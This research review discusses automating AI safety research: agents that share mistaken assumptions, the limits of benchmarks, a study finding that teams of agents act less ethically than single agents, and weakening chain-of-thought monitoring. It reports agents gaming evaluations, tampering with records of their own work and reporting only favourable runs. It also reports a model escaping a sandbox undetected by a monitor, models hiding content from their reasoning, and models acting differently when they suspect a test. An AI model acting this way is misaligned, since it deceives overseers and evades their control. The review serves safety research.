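Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and a forum can spread an assumption to agents that didn't start with it. Using different models helps only partly, since their errors are correlated too. Human reviewers also share biases. The calculation above is easy only because the shared assumption is known and has an assigned probability. In a real safety case, the shared assumption may be one that nobody has noticed.

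Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check closely. Another agent would test these studies by trying to use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. People would have less to read, but if the original papers shared a mistake, the condensed studies could score well by repeating it.

Training agents to make better judgements is also difficult. Developers could train them on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents will learn to predict a bad measure. Developers could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by letting two agents debate and having a person check the step that decides the debate. Some of the smaller judgements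 will still be hard, and current methods for this have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

### Letting benchmarks decide

Some safety research is easier to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues by starting with failures that public benchmarks already measure, so people can spend less time judging methods and more time building evaluations.

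Somebody still has to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Before accepting each benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time. A faulty benchmark misleads every agent that optimises against it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow once agents design the measures themselves.

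Chen and colleagues also concede that agents can't work on a failure nobody has measured. The failure may be new, or it may have seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark for it. Existing benchmarks can also miss rare failures. Those in the study average around 200 test examples, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear in such a benchmark only about 2% of the time. In a product with 50 million daily conversations, the same failure would occur 5,000 times a day.

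They also expect safety research to fall behind capability research when failures take longer to observe. With half-hour training runs, five agents could try roughly 150 methods in two days. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days and each agent ran one at a time, five agents would need 90 days for 150 trials.

The last problem they raise is cheating. Their monitors caught 39 cases, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A model that optimised its score more aggressively might manipulate the evaluation or report only its most favourable runs.

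Benchmarks therefore address Bowkis and colleagues' objection only for failures that people already know how to measure, and a safety case for a powerful new model has to cover other failures too.

### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved team

A team of agents may behave badly even if each agent behaves well alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compares a single agent with an "AI organisation", a team of agents with different roles and a common goal. The comparison covers 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical behaviour.

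In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advises a client, such as a regional bank that wants higher profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The bank's case involved discriminatory lending. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and one agent writes the proposal. A model then gives the proposal separate scores from 1 to 7 for business, using criteria from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using criteria from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave.

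In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coding agents, which approve one another's work. One program has to recommend the 50 news articles that will get the most views, but the fake articles in the data tend to be more popular. The other program has to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the programs and counted the fake articles recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

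Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent's ethics mark was 2.92 points higher on average. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics mark. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On a proposal to increase painkiller sales, for example, single agents scored 5.16 for ethics and teams scored 3.42.

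A model judge might simply prefer cautious wording, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, while the model judge gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The model judge exaggerated the gap somewhat, but the gap in people's ratings was also large.

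The agents' messages suggest why this happened. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Colleagues often ignored agents who raised concerns and stopped emailing them. In the news task, one agent had written a fairly balanced program but still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. These explanations are less certain than the gap itself because they come mainly from reading transcripts. Simple forms of extra review did not close the gap.

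The gap also depends heavily on the model. When the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy tasks, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap stayed at 0.142. GPT models showed a gap in only some of the tasks. The paper was earlier titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the "can be" in its current title fits these results better.

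Shen, Zhu and colleagues did not test research teams or any Claude model newer than Opus 4.5. Their findings probably apply most to centrally planned teams, where each agent sees only part of the problem. A planner might tell one agent to reduce a model's harmful answers without mentioning that the model must stay useful. In Chen and colleagues' teams, every agent worked on the whole problem and every method had to pass the same capability check, so this was less likely to happen.

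### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. This is useful in research because the same action, such as rerunning a method, can be honest or dishonest, and the agent's reasoning often shows which. The reasoning also records what an agent was thinking at the time, whereas the answers in Arcadia's check-ins came afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working.

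Monitoring helps less with the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. An agent that sincerely relies on a false assumption has no bad intention to reveal, and a monitor running on a similar model may make the same assumption. Monitoring is more likely to catch careless work, such as when an agent notices a fault in its data and doesn't mention the fault in the paper.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this poor control as reassuring. By November, other OpenAI researchers were more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. They found that models that predict text better can also solve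 more problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They consider both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

AISI reported similar trends on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change.

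The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

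AISI also instructed models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. When escaping required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

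Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, safety researchers learn less from the tests they have to rely on.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor, and that its agents had sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own work. But 凤凰网科技 reported that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

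A research project can last for days, so an elaborate deception would probably leave traces in an agent's reasoning. But many choices that distort a result are much smaller, such as which of five runs to report. A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing out its working may not need to write down its reasons for such a choice.

Weaker monitoring also matters for Bowkis and colleagues' assumption that the first generation of agents is not scheming. In May, they wrote that misalignment in models at the time was often easy to catch, because the models stated their intentions in their reasoning or did something obviously deceptive. If newer models do this less often, it will be harder to establish that the agents can be trusted to begin the research at all.
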